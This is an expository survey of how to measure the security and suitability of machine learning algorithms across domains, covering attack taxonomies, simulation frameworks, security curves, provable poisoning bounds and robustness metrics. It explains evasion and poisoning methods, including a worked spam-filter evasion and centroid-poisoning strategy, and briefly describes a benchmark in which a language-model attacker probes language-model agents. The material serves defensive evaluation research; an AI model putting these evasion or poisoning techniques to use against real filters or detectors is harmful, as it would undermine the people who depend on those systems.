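# Measuring the security and suitability of machine learning algorithms across application domains

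## What is being measured, and what would make the measurement domain-independent?

Machine learning is a way of making software from examples instead of hand-written rules. From a few thousand emails that people have marked as spam or not spam, a program can produce a filter for new mail. Such software also reads medical scans, watches computer networks for intruders and helps to steer cars, and in many of these jobs somebody stands to gain if it fails. Researchers call the study of attacks on such software adversarial machine learning. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) counted more than 11,000 references on the subject on a single preprint server between 2021 and July 2024 in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a catalogue of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

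A typical paper in that literature attacks or defends one kind of model on one kind of data. A company choosing software, or a regulator checking it, would like a more general way to measure how well a learning algorithm withstands attack and how well it suits its task, in any domain. A domain here is an application area with its own data, constraints and consequences of error, such as spam filtering or medical imaging.

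### Algorithms, models and systems

A learning algorithm is the procedure that turns training data into a model. The model is the trained predictor or, in software that writes text or makes images, the trained generator. In *The security of machine learning*, Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010) write the algorithm as H and the model as f, so training on a data set D gives f = H(D).

A deployed model is part of a larger system, which Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016), in *SoK*, describe as a pipeline. Sensors or databases supply raw input, software converts the input into features, the model produces an output, and something acts on that output. In a self-driving car, a camera captures an image, software converts it into pixels, the model labels it "stop sign", and the car brakes. An attacker can interfere at any stage, so the system can be insecure even if the model is sound.

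The field uses "model" and "algorithm" loosely. Vassilev and colleagues, for example, use them interchangeably, which does little harm in a catalogue of attacks. The distinction matters more for measurement, because testers can only attack models but usually want to make claims about the algorithm.

*What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (Suya, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) shows that poisoning can harm some models much more than others trained with the same algorithm. The paper tested the linear support vector machine, which draws a flat boundary between two classes of examples. The attacker had full knowledge of the training process and could add crafted examples amounting to 3% of the clean training set, a limit known as an attack budget. The best of four published attack methods raised the model's error by less than 4 percentage points on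 images of handwritten 6s and 9s, about 9 points on photographs of dogs and fish, and more than 30 points on the Enron collection of emails.

The four attacks performed much alike on any given data set, and logistic regression, another linear method, gave similar results, so most of the variation came from the data. A low starting error did not prevent damage. When the researchers removed the 3% of Enron emails closest to the boundary, the attack still raised the error by more than 30 points. Their theoretical analysis points to three properties that limit the damage to a linear learner: wide separation between the two classes, low variation within each class, and little room for the attacker to place the planted examples. The researchers acknowledge that the small rises in error on handwritten digits could reflect weak attacks, which is partly why they derive upper bounds on the damage any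 attack could do. The security of a linear support vector machine can therefore be judged only for a specified data set and attacker.

### The kinds of attack

A threat model specifies what the attacker wants, knows and can change. The usual vocabulary for this comes from Barreno and colleagues, who classify attacks along three axes and illustrate them with a spam filter.

The influence axis separates causative attacks, which alter the training data, from exploratory attacks, which target the trained model without affecting its training. The security violation axis separates integrity attacks, in which spam passes as legitimate mail, from availability attacks, in which the filter blocks so much legitimate mail that it becomes useless. The specificity axis separates targeted attacks, which concern one particular message, from indiscriminate attacks, which concern any message from a broad class.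 These three axes gave the original scheme eight combinations. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Huang, Joseph and colleagues (2011) added privacy as a further violation, in which the attacker uses the model's responses to infer confidential information. They acknowledged that the earlier version had missed it.

In a causative integrity attack, a spammer who plans to send the pitch "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" might send harmless messages some weeks earlier that use the same words in a different order: "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" A filter that counts words but ignores their order cannot tell the two apart, so the pitch gets through if the filter retrains on the harmless messages in time. In a causative availability attack, a dishonest merchant who wants the filter to block a competitor's orders might send spam full of ordinary business words. After retraining,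 the filter counts those words against legitimate mail.

Four names for attacks recur in the literature:

- Evasion is changing an input at the time of use so that the model errs.
- Poisoning is changing training data so that the resulting model errs.
- Membership inference is working out whether a given record was in the training data.
- Model extraction is recovering information about a model's internals, such as its architecture or parameters.

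Barreno and colleagues considered only detectors that sort inputs into harmful and benign, and they defined integrity and availability mainly through the two errors such a detector can make. Those definitions do not exactly fit a translation program, which has no harmful class. Vassilev and colleagues define an integrity violation more broadly, as one that forces a system to perform against its intended objectives. They define an availability attack as one that disrupts other people's timely and reliable access to the system, which includes attacks that only waste computing time. They describe their classification of attacks on predictive models as independent of the type of data, whether images, text, audio or network records. They do not recommend how much risk to accept, because they regard that as specific to each application.

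### Why ordinary testing does not measure security

The standard way to test a model is to hold back part of the data, train on the rest and count the errors on the held-back part. Cross-validation repeats this with different splits and averages the results. Both methods rest on the assumption that the data the model receives in use will follow the same distribution as the data already collected, which statisticians call stationarity.

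Huang and colleagues describe secure learning as a game. The defender chooses a learning algorithm H. The attacker, who may know H, chooses one procedure for corrupting the training data and another for corrupting the evaluation data. H then produces a model f from the corrupted training data, and the evaluator compares f's predictions on the corrupted evaluation data with the true labels. If neither procedure changes the data, the game reduces to an ordinary held-out test, which therefore measures performance only in the absence of an attack.

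Collecting more data does not fix this, because no one can predict from past data how many attacks will come or of what kind (Biggio, Fumera and Roli, 2014). *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* therefore presents a general framework for simulating attacks before deployment.

Papernot and colleagues add a problem that would remain even if the collected data were perfectly representative. Test accuracy is an average weighted by how often each kind of input occurs. A model can therefore score close to 100% while being wrong about a vast number of possible inputs that almost never occur on their own but that an attacker can produce.

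The stationarity assumption can also fail gradually, as the world changes. In Biggio, Carlini and colleagues, *Security of Machine Learning*, the proceedings of a 2022 seminar, Fabio Pierazzi of King's College London reported that even the best Android malware detectors of the time quickly lost performance when trained on older apps and tested on newer ones. Cross-validation, which mixes old and new apps, gives only an upper bound on what a detector will achieve.

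### Suitability

Suitability is how well an algorithm meets the needs of a task under its conditions of use. Accuracy is one part of it. *Measuring and Comparing Robustness of ML Algorithms Under Adversarial Attack*, a short 2017 paper, starts from the idea that a correct prediction has some utility to the user, and that what utility means may depend on many factors, including effectiveness and risk.

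One such factor is the harm done by each kind of mistake. Barreno and colleagues include a cost function in their formal model, which assigns a number to every combination of input, true label and predicted label. The function can be defined the same way in every domain, but its values have to come from the domain. In malware detection, a missed malicious program can do far more harm than a false alarm. The balance is different in spam filtering, where Huang and colleagues remark that a user whose filter blocks many legitimate messages is likely to switch it off and then see all the spam. Two models with identical accuracy can therefore differ in suitability, and which one is more suitable can change with the task.

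Suitability also depends on running costs. Pierazzi argued that a malware detector should be judged on the trade-off between its accuracy, the cost of having experts label new samples and the cost of quarantining doubtful ones. Measured suitability can also be misleading. Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2022) warn that subtle pitfalls in how researchers design and evaluate learning-based security systems can make them unfit for practical deployment. There are also limits in principle on how general a recommendation can be. Under the no-free-lunch theorems, for example, no algorithm is best when performance is averaged over all possible problems.

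A model can be secure without being suitable for its purpose, and vice versa. A filter that labels every message as spam is immune to evasion, but it is unsuitable because it also flags legitimate messages. A model that sorts a laboratory's own photographs may be easy to fool but still suitable if outsiders can't access it and insiders have no reason to fool it.

### Three meanings of "domain-independent"

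Something is domain-independent if people can use it without change in any domain. The term can describe a procedure, a metric or a score, and these are very different claims.

A domain-independent procedure has the same steps everywhere, and assessors fill in the details for their own domain. They state the threat model, choose the attacks, set the attack budget, run the attacks, and record the damage. A hospital or a bank could follow these steps without designing its own assessment, and an auditor could check that none had been skipped. However, the hospital's results would not necessarily be comparable with the bank's.

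A domain-independent metric keeps its meaning from one domain to the next. It would let a user compare several algorithms on her own data and report the outcome in a unit that people in other fields understand. "Percentage points of error added by 3% poisoning" can be computed in any domain, but its meaning changes because planting 3% of the training data takes very different amounts of effort. It is fairly easy against a spam filter that learns from incoming mail, and may be close to impossible against a hospital archive that specialists label by hand.

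The choice of unit also complicates comparisons between attacks. Suya and colleagues follow earlier work in measuring the increase in error, but concede that the ratio of the increase to the initial error might matter more in security-critical applications. An attack that raises error from 1% to 4% and one that raises it from 20% to 23% produce the same increase, but the first quadruples the number of mistakes while the second adds 15%.

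A domain-independent score is the most ambitious of the three. The number itself would hold across domains, so a user could look up an algorithm's security in a ranking instead of testing it. The support vector machine's results on digits and emails are evidence against such a score. *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions* (Ding, Lui and colleagues, 2019) gives a stronger argument, because even the task stays essentially the same in its examples.

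If points are spread evenly through a d-dimensional cube with sides of length 1 and labeled by whether their first coordinate exceeds 1/2, a perfect classifier makes no errors on unaltered points. If an attacker may shift every coordinate by up to ε, only the points within ε of the boundary are vulnerable, which is a share of 2ε. A reversible map can rearrange the points so that the label depends instead on whether the sum of all d coordinates exceeds d/2. A perfect classifier still makes no errors on unaltered points, but the attacker's small shifts now add up across all the coordinates, and the vulnerable share is at least 1 − 1/(4dε²). With ε = 0.1 and d = 784, the number of pixels in an MNIST handwritten-digit image, the error under attack rises from 20% to at least 96.8%.

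Real images show a milder version of the effect. Ding and colleagues rounded every pixel in MNIST to pure black or pure white, which leaves the digits about as legible as before. They then applied a training method that gives a provable upper limit on the error an attacker can cause. That limit was 3.00% on the rounded images and 37.70% on the originals. The 3.00% limit therefore depends on the data as well as the method and can't be assumed for images with grey pixels.

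The ranking of algorithms could still carry over from one domain to another even where their scores do not. That would help someone choose between two methods, and testing it requires comparing several algorithms across several domains.

### Where the question comes from

Researchers in computer security and machine learning took up this question together in September 2012, at a week-long workshop at Schloss Dagstuhl, a computer science centre in Germany. *Machine Learning Methods for Computer Security* records that participants reported a reluctance to use learning in security applications at all. They also saw a need to define security as an objective for learning, and for "benchmarks for assessing an algorithm's security". That phrase implies that security is a property of the algorithm, but the later poisoning results make it hard to call an algorithm secure without specifying the data.

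*Machine Learning Methods for Computer Security* (Joseph, Laskov and colleagues, 2013), the workshop's manifesto, included methodological issues among its priorities, especially new formal approaches with provable guarantees. It also listed applications outside traditional computer security where the same problems might arise, such as plagiarism detection, copyright enforcement and sentiment analysis. Because these applications were so varied, developing a separate method for each began to look like a lot of work.

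Progress since then has been uneven. *A Framework for Secure Learning* (2019), a book chapter that builds on the taxonomy of attacks, identifies themes common to disparate domains, but its framework assesses security "qualitatively" and doesn't produce a number. Ten years after the first workshop, Dagstuhl hosted the seminar at which Pierazzi spoke. In their report on it, Biggio and colleagues wrote that the field still had no comprehensive theory or design methodology. One of the seminar's working groups complained that papers concentrate on a few areas, above all computer vision, and neglect others that may attract attackers more, such as finance. As a result, there is little evidence on whether anything carries over between domains.

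Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai (2025), in *FRAME*, argue that earlier attempts at comprehensive risk assessment for machine learning were specific to single domains. They offer a general procedure, which they tried on six applications. A system's owner fills in a questionnaire about its task, its data, a particular attacker's access and the harm a breach would do, and software then ranks the possible attacks by risk. Using one procedure for every system but collecting answers specific to each seems sensible. However, the software estimates how likely each attack is to succeed from success rates that other researchers have published for similar systems, so the procedure relies on those rates carrying over, at least between systems with similar questionnaire answers.

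## Can one test procedure serve different applications?

For years, researchers had to design their own tests of how learning-based detectors performed under attack. Spam researchers rewrote emails, network security researchers disguised packets, and each group set its own rules for what the attacker could do. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2014) wrote in *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* that evaluation in a new domain "often must begin anew" and that its results are hard to compare with earlier ones.

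In 2014, Biggio and colleagues, three of the same researchers at the University of Cagliari, made the most direct attempt to fix this with a framework for simulating attacks before deployment. Image spam shows what happens when designers wait for real attacks instead. In 2006 spammers began putting their text into pictures, which text-based filters could not read. Designers added text recognition, spammers obscured the text with visual noise, and designers trained new classifiers on the visual features of the pictures.

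### The four steps

The designer first writes down an attack scenario, which describes the attacker's goal, knowledge and capabilities. The goal is expressed as a quantity to maximise, such as the share of spam that gets through. The attacker's knowledge covers the training data, the features, the type of learning algorithm, the trained model's parameters, and any answers the attacker can get by sending queries. For capabilities, the designer decides whether the attack reaches training data or test data, whether it changes the proportions of the classes, how many examples of each class it affects, and which features it can alter and by how much. The designer then derives the attack strategy, assuming that a rational attacker will make whichever permitted changes best serve the goal.

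The next step is a probability model of the data under that attack. Let Y be the true class of an example (legitimate or malicious), X its features, and A a yes-or-no variable for whether the attacker has altered it. Then:

p(X, Y, A) = p(Y) · p(A|Y) · p(X|Y, A)

Here p(Y) is the proportion of each class, p(A|Y) is the share of each class that the attacker alters, and p(X|Y, A) describes what altered and unaltered examples look like. The designer writes one such model for the training data and one for the test data. Anything the attack does not change keeps the same distribution as in the data already collected.

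A short sampling program, Algorithm 1 in the paper, then builds the data sets. For each example, it draws a class from p(Y), draws "altered" or "unaltered" from p(A|Y), and draws the features from p(X|Y, A). Often that last distribution has no formula, so the program picks at random from a stock of examples. The unaltered ones come from the collected data, and the altered ones come from any technique that simulates the attack. The designer can therefore reuse older techniques for rewriting spam or disguising packets. If each attack example depends on the ones before it, as in some poisoning attacks, the designer adds them one at a time.

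Finally, the designer trains the model on the constructed training set and measures its performance on the constructed test set, using the domain's usual measures. The designer can then repeat the procedure with a larger attack budget or a better-informed attacker.

The probability model can also represent several attacks at once, using several A variables, as well as changes over time in the distribution of unaltered examples. A designer can therefore test a spam filter against new attacks while legitimate mail also changes.

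### A spam filter worked by hand

The paper's spam attack is simple enough to work through by hand. A linear filter gives each word a weight, adds up the weights of the words in a message, adds a constant, and classifies the message as spam if the total is zero or more. Here are two invented filters, both with a constant of −0.5, and a spam message that contains the first three words.

| Word | In the message? | Weight in filter A | Weight in filter B |
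|---|---|---|---|
| prize | yes | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| cheap | yes | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| click | yes | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| meeting | no | −1.6 | −1.0 |
| thanks | no | −0.9 | −1.0 |
| invoice | no | −0.4 | −0.9 |

Both filters give the message a score of 3.8 − 0.5 = 3.3, so both catch it. Suppose the attacker knows the weights and can make at most two changes. Misspelling a word with a positive weight, so that the filter no longer recognises it, lowers the score by that weight. Adding a word with a negative weight lowers the score by the size of that weight. Since these effects add up, the best attack is to make the two changes that lower the score most.

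Misspelling "prize" as "pr1ze" lowers filter A's score to 1.3, and adding "meeting" lowers it to −0.3, so the message passes as legitimate. The two best changes against filter B are misspelling "prize" and "cheap", which leave the score at 0.7. Filter B still classifies the message as spam, and the attacker needs a third change. The two filters are equally good on the original message, but filter A relies more heavily on a couple of words.

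This shortcut works only for linear models. For models with curved boundaries, the effect of one change depends on the others. In the chapter on support vector machines, Biggio and colleagues search for good attacks by gradient descent, which repeatedly makes the small change that lowers the score fastest.

### Three trials

Biggio and colleagues tried the framework on spam filtering, biometric authentication and network intrusion detection.

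For spam, they took 20,000 emails from a public collection in order of arrival, training on the first 10,000 and testing on the next 10,000. They imagined a designer choosing between a linear support vector machine and logistic regression, each with a vocabulary of 1,000, 2,000, 10,000 or 20,000 words, for a total of eight models. The attacker knows every weight and alters every spam message in the test set using the method above. Because losing a legitimate email is worse than seeing a spam message, they scored each model by how much spam it caught at false alarm rates between 0 and 10%.

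Without an attack, the eight models performed very similarly, so a designer using an ordinary test would have had no reason to prefer any of them. Under attack, their scores fell at very different rates. Logistic regression with 20,000 words stayed ahead of the other seven at every budget, but every model's score reached zero somewhere between 30 and 50 changed words, when all the spam in the test set passed as legitimate. The test therefore clearly supports choosing that model, but suggests that none of the eight would withstand a well-informed and persistent spammer.

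The biometric system compares a person's face and fingerprint with stored records of the user they claim to be. Each comparison produces a similarity score, and the system accepts the person if the two scores together are sufficiently more typical of genuine users than of impostors. Researchers tested the common belief that such a system is safer than a single check because an impostor would have to fake both traits. They used real matching scores for 517 people and let each impostor fake one trait.

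A system that combines face and fingerprint checks, set to accept 90% of genuine users, accepted 0.1% of impostors in an ordinary test. It accepted about 10% of impostors who used a faked face and about 70% of those who used a faked fingerprint. A likely reason is that the system multiplies the evidence from the two checks, so an excellent fingerprint score can outweigh a poor face score.

These figures depend on the strong assumption that every fake fingerprint is a perfect copy. Making hundreds of rubber fingerprints is tedious, so the researchers simulated them by giving each impostor the score that the real user had obtained. They acknowledge that this may be too pessimistic, and the 70% should be read as the result for an impostor with a flawless copy. It is still good evidence that two checks are not automatically safer than one, provided that someone can make a good enough copy.

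The third trial concerned a detector that learns what normal network traffic looks like and raises an alarm at anything else. It represents each packet by how often each of the 256 possible byte values occurs, and it periodically retrains on recent traffic. Shuffling the bytes of an intrusive packet destroys its harmful function but leaves the counts unchanged, so an attacker can send shuffled packets while the detector is collecting training data and teach it that those counts are normal.

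The designer in this trial has to choose γ, a setting that controls how tightly the model fits individual training packets. The training set contained 20,000 legitimate packets from one day, and the test set contained 20,000 from the next day plus 205 malicious ones. On clean data, γ = 0.5 did slightly better than γ = 0.01. Once roughly 200 planted packets made up about 1% of the training data, γ = 0.5 did worse, and its performance kept falling as that share grew. With γ = 0.01, performance hardly changed until planted packets made up more than 30% of the training data. With γ = 0.5, the model forms a peak around every training packet, including the planted ones, so it learns to accept packets that resemble them.

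The planted packets had exactly the same features as the intrusions in the test set. This is the best case for the attacker, but it is plausible because attackers know which intrusions they are planning. A designer who thinks nobody could plant even 1% of the training data might reasonably keep γ = 0.5.

### What each application had to supply

The four steps were the same in all three trials. The table lists what the researchers had to decide afresh.

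| | Spam filter | Face and fingerprint check | Intrusion detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker's goal | Get as much spam as possible accepted | Pass as one particular user | Get as many intrusions as possible accepted |
| Attacker's knowledge | Vocabulary and trained weights | The user's identity and the traits in use | Features and general type of model |
| Allowed changes | Add or disguise a set number of words per message | Fake one of the two traits | Plant up to half of the training data |
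| Simulation of the attack | Switch the words with the largest useful weights | Copy the real user's score | Copy the features of the test intrusions |
| Performance measure | Spam caught at false alarm rates up to 10% | Impostors accepted at a given rate of genuine acceptances | Intrusions caught at false alarm rates up to 10% |

The general parts are the list of questions about the attacker, the formula for the data, the sampling program and the comparison with an ordinary test. They make the designer state assumptions that earlier studies often left implicit, and they let a reader see that the spammer in the first trial knows much more than the impostor in the second. The rest comes from the domain, including the simulation of the attack, which affects the result most. Biggio and colleagues acknowledge that their method offers only high-level guidelines for simulating attacks because it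 is not specific to an application. They also note that the results depend on the data the designer has.

The results cannot be compared directly across applications. The spam filters fail after 30 to 50 changed words, and one version of the intrusion detector starts to fail at 1% poisoning, but changed words cannot be converted into planted packets. Even where two trials use the same performance measure, their attack budgets are in different units.

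The three applications in the trials are also similar, since each system separates legitimate from malicious inputs, and the data model is built around those two classes. Extending it to a medical classifier with a dozen diagnoses looks fairly easy, because Y can take more values and the designer can specify which errors help the attacker. Extending it to software that writes text looks harder, because there may be no single correct label. The framework lists attacks on privacy among the possible goals, but its last three steps measure performance on altered data, so they can miss a model that leaks its training records without making more errors.

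The three trials share another weakness. The researchers changed lists of words instead of emails, matching scores instead of fingerprints, and byte counts instead of packets, so they never made the altered objects themselves. This made the trials easier to run and is a large part of why one sampling program could serve all three. But a real spammer has to produce a message that still sells something, and a test on word lists does not check for that.

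In the chapter on support vector machines, Biggio and colleagues applied the framework to handwritten digits and to malware hidden in PDF files. They compared an attacker who knows the model with one who knows only the features and the type of algorithm. The second attacker trains a substitute model on similar data, develops an attack against it, and uses that attack on the real target. This attack reliably evaded detection, so hiding a model's parameters may protect it less than designers hope. The comparison was easy to set up because the scenario specifies the attacker's knowledge separately.

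### Security curves

Repeating a test with increasingly strong attacks gives a security curve, which plots performance against attack strength. The left end of the curve is the ordinary test result. In the toy example, filter A's curve for the single message drops to zero at two changes, and filter B's drops to zero at three.

The general idea is the same in every domain, but the horizontal axis differs. In the spam trial it was the number of changed words, and in the intrusion trial it was the share of planted packets. The biometric trial had no such axis, because a fake was either absent or perfect. A designer could create one by grading fakes by quality, but would need a model of how real fakes score, which the researchers left to later work.

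In *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli (2017) traced the connections between this early work on security applications and the later, much larger literature on deep networks that classify images. Studies in the image literature commonly test at one fixed budget, as does RobustBench, a widely used public ranking of image models. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), again including Biggio, Fumera and Roli, argue for returning to the whole curve.

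For each image, the researchers search for the smallest change that makes the model err. If d(x) is the size of that change for image x, the height of the curve at budget ε is the share of images with d(x) greater than ε. One set of searches therefore gives the result for every budget. A search can miss the smallest change, which makes the model look more robust than it is, so the researchers run several attack methods on each image and use the smallest change that any of them finds.

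The researchers tested 30 models trained to resist attack, 20 on small photographs from the CIFAR-10 collection and 10 on larger ones from ImageNet. The models' ranking depended heavily on the budget. When the size of a change was measured by the square root of the summed squared pixel changes, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 models moved by at least five places as the budget varied. When it was measured by the largest change to any one pixel, all 10 ImageNet models moved by at least two. Fewer curves crossed beyond the standard budget on the second measure, with only one such pair found. Still, a ranking at a single budget is a weak basis for choosing a model unless the user has a reason to care about that budget.

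Scionis and colleagues also offer a way to rank models without choosing a budget. They divide the area under a model's curve by the area under the curve of an imaginary best model, which is as robust on each image as the pool's most robust model for that image. The area under a model's curve is the average size of the smallest successful change, counting images that the model already gets wrong as zero. For the message in the toy example, fooling filter A takes two changes and fooling filter B takes three, so A scores 2/3 and B scores 1.

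This is convenient, but the score depends on the pool as much as on the model. If someone adds a filter that takes six changes to fool, A's score falls from 0.67 to 0.33 although A has not changed. The area also weights all budgets equally, including those that no real attacker would need or could manage. A user who knows roughly what attackers can do in her domain would learn more by reading the curve at the corresponding budget.

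A plot with one axis also cannot easily show the effect of attacks that combine several methods. *SecMLOps* (2026), which proposes security practices for the whole life of a machine learning system, tests two attacks together by holding one fixed and varying the other. Against a standard evasion attack at the highest strength tested, the proposed system's miss rate stayed below 25%, while the best alternative's reached about 35%. When 5% of the training data was also poisoned, the rates were below 30% and nearly 45%. The gap between the two systems was wider under the combined attack, which separate tests of each attack could have missed.

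### Proving a limit instead of simulating an attack

*A framework for quantitative security analysis of machine learning* (Laskov and Kloft, 2009), published five years before the Cagliari framework, proposed a procedure that begins similarly but ends differently. The analyst formally describes the learning algorithm and the attacker, states the limits on the attacker, works out the best possible attack within those limits, and derives an upper bound on what that attack can achieve.

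Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, carried this out in detail for a very simple detector. The detector keeps the average of the examples it has learned from, called the centroid, and updates it as new examples arrive. It raises an alarm at any new example farther than a distance r from the centroid. An attacker whose exploit lies outside the accepted region can send harmless-looking examples just inside the boundary, on the side facing the exploit. Each one moves the centroid a little closer to the exploit, until the exploit falls within the region.

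If the detector gives each new example a weight of 1/n, every attack example moves the centroid by r/n, so i of them move it by i/n radii. The number of attack examples needed therefore grows only in proportion to the distance. A detector that keeps every example is harder to move, because each new example counts for less than the one before. In that case, i attack examples move the centroid by at most ln(1 + i/n) radii, so moving it three radii takes about 19n examples instead of 3n. But such a detector also adapts more and more slowly to legitimate changes in traffic.

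The most useful result concerns an attacker who controls only a share ν of the incoming traffic. Let D be the centroid's displacement from its original position, in radii. With each new example, the attacker moves the centroid forward by ν/n on average, and legitimate examples pull it back by (1 − ν)D/n. These effects balance when D = ν/(1 − ν), so on average the attack can never push the centroid beyond that point, however long it continues. An exploit that needs a displacement of D can therefore succeed only if the attacker controls at least D/(1 + D) of the traffic.

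The researchers applied this to 2,950 real web requests and 20 kinds of exploit. The required displacements ranged from 0.058 to 0.179 radii, so the attacker would need between 5.5% and 15.2% of the traffic. They checked the 15.2% prediction by simulation, and the attack failed with 14% of the traffic and succeeded with 16%.

The simple formula assumes that the detector keeps accepting all legitimate examples while the centroid moves. Kloft and Laskov also prove a version without that assumption, for a system that stops learning if its false alarm rate exceeds a set limit. With a limit of 0.5%, the most an attacker with 15.2% of the traffic can move the centroid rises only slightly, from 0.179 to 0.185 radii.

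They also tested attacks that were closer to real ones than those of the Cagliari researchers. In a separate experiment, which assumed an attacker who controls all the incoming traffic, they converted the ideal attack points into web requests by joining pieces of genuine ones, and hid the result in a part of the request that servers should ignore. The centroid then moved about half as fast as they had expected, which they attributed to the approximations involved in producing valid requests. This is one measurement from one domain, but it suggests that simulating attacks on features alone can overstate what an attacker would achieve.

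An upper bound is worth more than a simulated attack because it also covers attacks within the stated limits that nobody has thought of. Kloft and Laskov even say that experiments cannot establish security. But upper bounds are hard to derive. The first two steps of their procedure can serve any domain, but the last two need new mathematics for each algorithm, and they accept that a useful analysis has to address specific attacks on specific algorithms. Their own example uses one of the simplest learning algorithms. Biggio and colleagues object that a full analytical model may be very difficult to develop for real applications, and this seems right for most systems in use.

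Both groups studied the poisoning of intrusion detectors on web traffic, but their results are hard to compare. Kloft and Laskov calculate the share of poisoned traffic needed to let one particular exploit through. The Cagliari trial measures how much detection falls across a whole set of intrusions at a given share of poisoned traffic. The two papers therefore don't show which detector is safer.

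### Procedures since then

Later general procedures mostly cover more of the system and rely more on expert judgement. One example is *Test and Evaluation of Systems with Embedded Machine Learning Components*, published in 2023 by Smith, Martinez and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States. It adapts the routine of a red team, a group hired to attack a system to find its weaknesses. The team agrees on goals and threat models, recruits members who know the domain as well as machine learning, gathers information, and finds the points where someone could interfere with the model. It then plans and carries out attacks, works out how the damage would affect the system's purpose, and writes a report.

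The procedure covers threats that the 2014 framework leaves out. For example, an attacker might swap the saved model file for another or edit the threshold at which the system acts, and resampling the test data would not reveal either change. The team also assesses suitability by checking whether the training data resembles the data the system will process in use, whether the chosen metric matches the system's purpose, and whether anyone is watching for changes after deployment. It then rates the data, the model's evaluation, its performance in deployment and its trustworthiness as high, medium or low risk.

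Those ratings use the same words in every domain, but they rest on judgements such as whether biases in the data are "significant" or "moderate". Smith and colleagues describe no trial of the procedure, so it is unclear whether two teams would give the same system the same rating. The researchers also class the training data, the evaluation data and the trained model as critical to an overall assessment, but a buyer of commercial software may have access to none of them.

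FRAME, the questionnaire-based procedure from 2025, instead estimates risk without running any attacks. For each attack on a fixed list, Shapira and colleagues multiply a feasibility score, based on the owner's answers, by a success rate estimated from published studies. They calculate this likelihood separately for the digital and physical versions of the attack, combine the two, and multiply the result by the harm the owner expects, scaling the product to a risk score from 0 to 10. For example, if the digital version has a likelihood of 0.5 and the physical version 0.2, the combined likelihood is 1 − 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.6. With a harm score of 0.7, the risk score is 10 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 4.2.

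The score of 4.2 can't be compared across domains because the feasibility scores are relative to the other attacks on the same system. The most feasible attack gets the top value of 1 even if it would be very hard to carry out. The result can help an owner decide which attack to worry about first, but it can't show that a hospital's system is safer than a bank's.

The success rates are another weak point. Of the publications in FRAME's database, 56% concern computer vision and 21% cybersecurity. When no publication closely matches a system, the software uses less similar ones and gives them less weight. A language model extracted the records from the papers, and in a manual check of 50 of them the average accuracy score was 0.8. Shapira and colleagues report strong agreement with experts across their six applications. This is encouraging for the rankings but weaker evidence for the success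 rates, because an expert can agree on which attack matters most without knowing how often it would work.

Lists of attacks also go out of date. In 2014 Biggio and colleagues wrote that attacks on a trained model's availability were possible in some applications but not of interest at the time. FRAME's list of harms includes one such attack, in which inputs make a model waste computing time and energy.

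The idea of describing the attacker before the test has carried over to systems that did not exist in 2014. *Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) presents a benchmark for language-model agents in which the attacker is also a language model and changes its approach over several turns of a conversation. The benchmark treats the attacker's model, the scenario, the software around the defending agent, the history of the interaction and the search budget as part of the measurement. Average scores hid weaknesses in particular scenarios, and the history and state of the interaction affected which failures were found. The first step of the 2014 framework fits this setting well, but the sampling program does not, at least in its basic form, because it draws examples independently, while each message in a conversation depends on those before it.

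All these procedures need somebody to describe the attacker in advance. *SHERLOC* (2026) criticises this because real attackers' knowledge, abilities and aims may be unknown or may change. It proposes inferring from observed attacks what kind of attacker would have behaved that way, then building a defence against that attacker. The experiments cover linear and polynomial learning methods, which are far simpler than most models now in use. The method also needs attacks to learn from, so it could correct a designer's assumptions after deployment but could not replace them beforehand.

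## Do measures of resistance to manipulated data carry over between domains?

Whatever procedure they follow, testers mostly measure three quantities for evasion and two for poisoning.

### Three measures of evasion

Robust accuracy is accuracy on inputs altered by an attack within a stated budget. For a model f, test inputs x with true labels y, and a budget ε:

robust accuracy(ε) = share of test inputs for which f(x + δ) = y for every change δ of size at most ε

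Nobody can try every possible δ, so testers count the inputs on which an attack fails, which gives an upper limit on the true figure.

The second measure is the smallest successful change to an input, from which Scionis and colleagues drew their security curves:

d(x) = size of the smallest δ for which f(x + δ) ≠ y

Robust accuracy at ε is the height of such a curve at a budget of ε. Suppose five images have d(x) values of 0, 0.02, 0.04, 0.05 and 0.30, where 0 means that the model already gets the image wrong. Robust accuracy is then 60% at a budget of 0.03 and 20% at 0.06. The average smallest change, 0.082, can make the model seem more robust than it is, since a budget of 0.05 is enough to defeat it on four of the five images.

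The third measure applies to attackers who cannot see inside the model and must learn from its outputs. Let q(x) be the number of altered inputs an attacker submits before one within the budget succeeds. Testers report the median of q(x), or the share of inputs on which the attack succeeds within a fixed number of queries.

Query counts are hard to compare across domains, even though they have no units to convert, because the expense and risk of making a query vary enormously. A thousand requests to an online translation service may cost almost nothing, while a thousand suspicious card payments would probably get the card blocked. Some systems also don't give the attacker a clear answer. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, call these systems "invisible" and give Facebook's spam defences as an example. Ordinary users of an invisible system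 may not know whether, when or why it reacted to them, and an attacker in that position can learn little from each query.

### What a distance stands for

The first two measures depend on how the size of a change is defined. Image researchers usually measure it with one of three norms, which are standard ways of turning a list of changes into a single number. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any one pixel, the L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and the L0 norm is the number of pixels changed.

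Brightening every pixel of a 784-pixel image by 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1, is a change of 0.1 in L∞, 2.8 in L2 and 784 in L0. Turning a single black pixel white is a change of 1 in all three. The single-pixel change is therefore larger by L∞ but smaller by L2 and L0. A model that resists one kind of change may not resist the other. Xiong, Buffett and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Robust and Trustworthy Machine Learning System Development*, describe earlier work in which altering one pixel drastically changed how a network classified an image.

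These norms all stand in for "a change that does not matter". The altered picture must show the same thing as before, since otherwise the model's new answer might be correct. No formula captures that, but a slight change in brightness rarely turns a picture of a cat into one of a dog, so a small distance is a practical substitute. It is imperfect even for images, because shifting a photograph one pixel to the left, or the rounding that Ding and colleagues applied to handwritten digits, can change many pixel values a great deal and leave the content intact.

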